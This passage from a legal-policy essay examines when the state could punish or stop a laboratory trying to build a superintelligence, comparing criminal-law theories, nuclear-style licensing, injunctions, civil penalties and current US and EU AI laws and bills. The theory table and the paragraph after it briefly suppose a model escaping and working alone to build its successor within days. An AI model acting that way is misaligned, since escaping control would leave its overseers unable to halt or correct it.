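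Ferzan rejects a similar argument by Simester and von Hirsch. In her view, a driver who runs a red light at noon, with nobody in sight, does no wrong. But she accepts that someone who drives at 100 miles an hour among other cars undermines the speed limit for everyone, even if he can do it safely. A laboratory that breaks a compute limit is more like the speeding driver, because its competitors may break the limit too rather than fall behind. That makes the breach wrong, but much less wrong than trying to build a superintelligence.

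### Fair warning

People should be able to find out in advance what is illegal. As Simester and von Hirsch put it, in a line Ferzan quotes with approval, "Criminal convictions are not like birthday presents." Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and experts have not agreed on a test for whether a system outperforms people in most domains. A developer might therefore not know he had committed the crime until a jury convicted him.

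American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that set a minimum of 15 years in prison for certain gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause counted as violent any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Samuel Johnson had an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. To decide whether that counted, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases, but in *Johnson* it held that the clause was unconstitutionally vague.

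A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would have a similar flaw, because jurors would have to guess the results of imagined future training runs. But the Court did not question laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. A ban on superintelligence itself would be easier to defend if the statute named the tests a system must pass to count as superintelligent and required proof that the defendant knew the system would pass them or was reckless about whether it would.

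Duff and Marshall mention another possible reply, that the real message of an alcohol limit may be "Don't drink and drive", so that anyone who drives after drinking knows he risks breaking the law. A laboratory that tries to get as close to superintelligence as the law allows has been similarly warned. Oddly, the warning can be clearest for the earlier offence, because a developer can calculate the size of a stage 3 run in advance.

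### Which stages each theory would let the state punish

The table covers directors who firmly intend to build a superintelligence. Its entries are inferences from general principles, not the philosophers' own conclusions about AI.

| Theory | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fair imputation (Simester and von Hirsch) | No | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Yes |
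| Unleashed risk (Alexander and Ferzan) | No | No | Unlikely | Only for risks such as theft or escape | Yes, once the model is working alone |
| Preventive justice (Ashworth and Zedner) | No | No | Modest penalty at most | Modest penalty at most | Yes |
| Limits on new crimes (Husak) | No | No | Only if a narrower law would fail | Likely | Yes |
| Regulation first (Duff and Marshall) | Unlikely | If they break a licensing rule | If they break a compute limit | If they break a rule on such training | Yes |

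The theories disagree most about stage 3. Alexander and Ferzan would let officials stop the run but probably not punish anyone for it, whereas Duff and Marshall could support a conviction if the directors had broken a reasonable limit. The choice of theory matters even more for a laboratory that wants only a coding tool. Simester and von Hirsch would probably protect the laboratory from punishment unless it helped someone else build a superintelligence, but under the regulation-first approach it would be guilty of the same breach as the directors.

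By stage 5 all of these theories would allow punishment, so even the one that delays liability longest doesn't require the state to wait for a superintelligence. But if the model needed only a few days to build its successor, there would be little time to arrest anyone. A government that accepted Alexander and Ferzan's theory would have to rely on regulators with the power to halt the project before stage 5.

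## The record of licences, injunctions and civil penalties

Regulators in other industries already halt dangerous projects, usually without proving what anyone intended. A licensing law makes it illegal to take a certain step without permission. An injunction is a court order that requires or forbids a named person to do something, such as start a particular training run. A civil penalty is a fine that a government can obtain by showing that a breach is more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal law backs all three, because defying an injunction is contempt of court, which can lead to prison, and working without a licence is often a crime.

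Civil enforcement is useful at stage 3 mainly because a government with a licensing law has to prove only that the run is too large and that the laboratory has no licence. The lower standard of proof wouldn't help much on its own. In the earlier example, a juror who learned about a run of 10²⁶ FLOP put the chance that the laboratory wanted a superintelligence at 22%, which also falls short of "more likely than not".

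### How nuclear licensing works

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds a commercial reactor. It can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for a single combined licence. Approval can take years. Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for two reactors in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012.

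"Construction" needs a definition, just as "develop" does. The commission's 2007 rules allowed a company to clear and excavate the site and have parts made elsewhere before it had permission, but not to lay the foundations of structures that matter for safety. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules, so the details may change, but the statute itself requires a licence. An AI regulator could similarly let the laboratory buy chips in stage 2 and require a licence before stage 3.

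Under section 232 of the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction if the commission judges that someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The government doesn't have to show a substantial step or a criminal purpose. It used this section against *The Progressive*.

The commission can also act without a court. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the commission fined its owner $1.25 million.

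Nuclear regulators can check a reactor design against many known kinds of accident. An AI regulator would have much less evidence for judging whether a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP was safe, and might approve nearly every application or refuse nearly every one.

A drafter should also copy the wording about planned violations. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it applied the ordinary test to a federal agency's request for an injunction because Congress had not clearly set a different one. If an AI statute didn't set its own test, a laboratory could argue that a one-in-ten chance of a superintelligence is not "likely" harm. The statute should therefore make a planned unlicensed run sufficient grounds for an injunction.

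### When a civil penalty counts as criminal

A legislature can't avoid the protections of a criminal trial just by calling a punishment civil. John Hudson, who controlled two small Oklahoma banks, allegedly used them to arrange loans for his own benefit. He and two colleagues settled with a federal regulator, paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking. Prosecutors then indicted them over the same loans.

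In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court let the prosecution continue because the earlier penalties were civil, so the men were not facing criminal punishment twice. Courts accept a legislature's labelling of a penalty as civil unless there is "the clearest proof" that it is really criminal. They consider, among other things, whether the penalty depends on a guilty state of mind, whether the law has traditionally treated it as punishment, and whether it is excessive for a purpose other than punishment.

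A fine of $1 million a day for an unlicensed run would probably pass this test, but a fine equal to the laboratory's whole value, imposed only on companies that wanted a superintelligence, might not. Even a civil fine can require a jury. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, so a new AI department might have to sue for some of its fines.

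Similar limits apply to contempt. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court held that $52 million in fines against a union for breaking an injunction during a coal strike were criminal, so the union should have had a jury trial. A fine that grows each day until a laboratory switches off its chips is easier to defend as civil, because the laboratory can end it by obeying.

### What current AI laws allow

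The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed that threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of stage 3 before it ends. It can demand information, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. But it can't stop the training run, because the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market.

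California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no one the power to forbid a training run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety duties before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

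New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers also have to register with the state. This lets officials know who is building frontier models, but it doesn't require them to approve each training run.

Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The office of Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts groups the bill with the California and New York laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), which suggests that it is also mainly about transparency. If so, it couldn't stop stage 3 either.

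The fastest government action against a frontier model so far relied on export controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. The episode is good evidence that officials can stop a release quickly, but weaker evidence that they can stop training, which Anthropic could presumably have continued. It also shows that, because the power requires so little proof, officials can easily use it before anyone has tested whether it is lawful.

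### What the American bills would add

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill for a moratorium on data centres, S. 4214, would apply earliest. It would bar anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes laws on product approval, jobs, electricity prices and other matters, and expressly ends the moratorium. The bill covers any site used to develop AI "at scale", as well as many densely packed or liquid-cooled sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. The stage 3 cluster draws about 70 megawatts. The laboratory could still carry out the run if it already had a suitable data centre.

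S. 4214 lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, inspect sites and attach conditions to future permits, but it contains no fines for illegal construction and doesn't mention injunctions. The government could still sue for one. In *United States v. Republic Steel* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed an injunction against steel companies whose waste was filling a river in Chicago, although the statute didn't expressly provide for it. But that decision was five to four, and today's Court might be less willing to allow a remedy the statute doesn't mention. The bill would also stop American chips from going to AI data centres in countries without comparable laws, which would affect the Malaysian part of the four-country run.

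The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released in June. It would license auditors but not training runs. Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP could face civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could seek injunctions to make them comply. Large developers would have to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. If a laboratory promised in its framework not to start a run without certain safeguards, a court might be able to stop a run that lacked them, but the laboratory could avoid that risk by promising less. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at model development, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

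In July Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the safety provisions. Under the bill, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it, so the requirement is not really a licence. The penalty is $10,000 a day, which comes to $300,000 for a month-long run on chips worth about $3 billion. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply, since it covers violations of the same section.

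The bill requires only large companies to register, and a company counts as large only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that sells nothing and says it will build only a superintelligence wouldn't have to register, even though it would be the easiest to convict of an attempt.

| Bill | Early step it controls | Penalty | Could it stop stage 3 in advance? |
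|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading a data centre | None stated | Only if the laboratory needs a new or upgraded data centre |
| Great American AI Act draft | None directly | Up to $1 million a day | Only if the run breaks the laboratory's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Developing a model without a disclosure statement | $10,000 a day, possibly more | Only until the laboratory files the statement |
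| Sanders-Casar bill | Large-scale training during the pause, then work without a charter | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution | Yes during the pause; afterwards, if it has no charter |

The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to nuclear licensing. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to set up "model review processes" covering development as well as deployment. But the Los Angeles Times mentions federal approval only before deployment, so a company with a charter might be able to start stage 3 without further approval. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention injunctions. If the bill lacks them, the sponsors should add them using section 232's wording.

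Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would apply later still. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. The new Congress may prefer a different approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December 2026 that the shape of its AI legislation was still unclear and that states might move faster.

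### What deters companies

A penalty can also discourage people from starting a run. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence does.

One study in his review, by David Lee and Justin McCrary, followed young offenders in Florida as they turned 18 and began to face much harsher adult sentences, and found that their offending barely fell. Another, by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, looked at Californians who already had two "strikes" and faced 25 years to life for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. That effect is real but small for such a severe sentence.

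*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined the results of 58 studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other measures used to regulate companies. Laws and punishments had weak or inconsistent effects on their own. Regular inspections that included advice to the industry looked more promising, and a mixture of measures worked best.

Most of this research concerns offences that people and companies can repeat, such as theft, pollution and breaches of safety rules. Researchers can count violations before and after an inspection, and a company that pays one fine may behave better next time. But a superintelligence project might need only one illegal run. Its directors may also expect so much money or power from success that no fine would deter them, or they may believe they are saving the world.

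The finding about the likelihood of getting caught probably does apply here, because 100,000 chips are hard to hide and few companies own that many. Regular inspections are therefore likely to deter more than raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20. Engineers and suppliers should be easier to deter than directors, since they usually have less to gain.

But deterrence that works well for pollution could still be inadequate here. Suppose 20 laboratories can carry out a prohibited run and each has a 5% chance of defying the law. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator who could tolerate one polluter in 20 could not accept a 64% chance of a prohibited run, so the law needs a way to stop the run itself.

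### Stage 3 by both routes

Suppose the law bans superintelligence, requires a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and allows injunctions against planned violations. Officials learn that the example laboratory, which has no licence, will start its month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP next week.

| Route | What the government must prove | When it can act | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for attempting to create a superintelligence | Purpose and a substantial step, beyond reasonable doubt | Perhaps during stage 3, with good evidence of a plan | Innocent people may go to prison |
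| Prosecution for an unlicensed run | The run's size and at least recklessness about it, beyond reasonable doubt | About three days into the run, or earlier as an attempt | Innocent people may go to prison, probably for less time |
| Injunction | That an unlicensed run is probably about to start | Before the run | Idle chips and a delayed product |
| Civil penalty | That an unlicensed run probably took place | After the breach | Money, which the government can repay |

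An injunction is the only one of these designed to stop the run before it starts. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. An order issued that way normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, roughly the price in 2025, leaving 100,000 idle costs about $4.8 million a day, or $67 million over two weeks. A private company that asks for such an order usually has to provide security against the other side's losses, but the federal government doesn't. Congress could require the government to compensate laboratories it stops by mistake, which would also make officials more careful.

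With a warrant, police can quickly arrest suspects and seize chips on probable cause, a lower standard than "more likely than not". But they need reason to believe that someone has already committed a crime, and a trial may be a year or more away. In England, the Attorney General can sometimes ask a civil court to forbid a planned crime, though judges grant such injunctions cautiously.

The civil route has its own weaknesses. Permanently refusing a licence could do far more harm than a two-week shutdown if the model would have helped to develop new medicines. Officials could also use the low standard of proof against a company they disliked. A laboratory should therefore get a prompt hearing, written reasons and an appeal, even if its chips stay off in the meantime.

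An injunction also cannot stop a run that nobody knows about, and over a month a fine of $1 million a day would add only 1% to the cost of the chips. If a laboratory hides its run or ignores a court order, the government has no civil remedy likely to deter it. Prosecution makes most sense in those cases. Concealment or defiance is much easier to prove than a wish to build a superintelligence, and it shows that the managers knew they were breaking the law.
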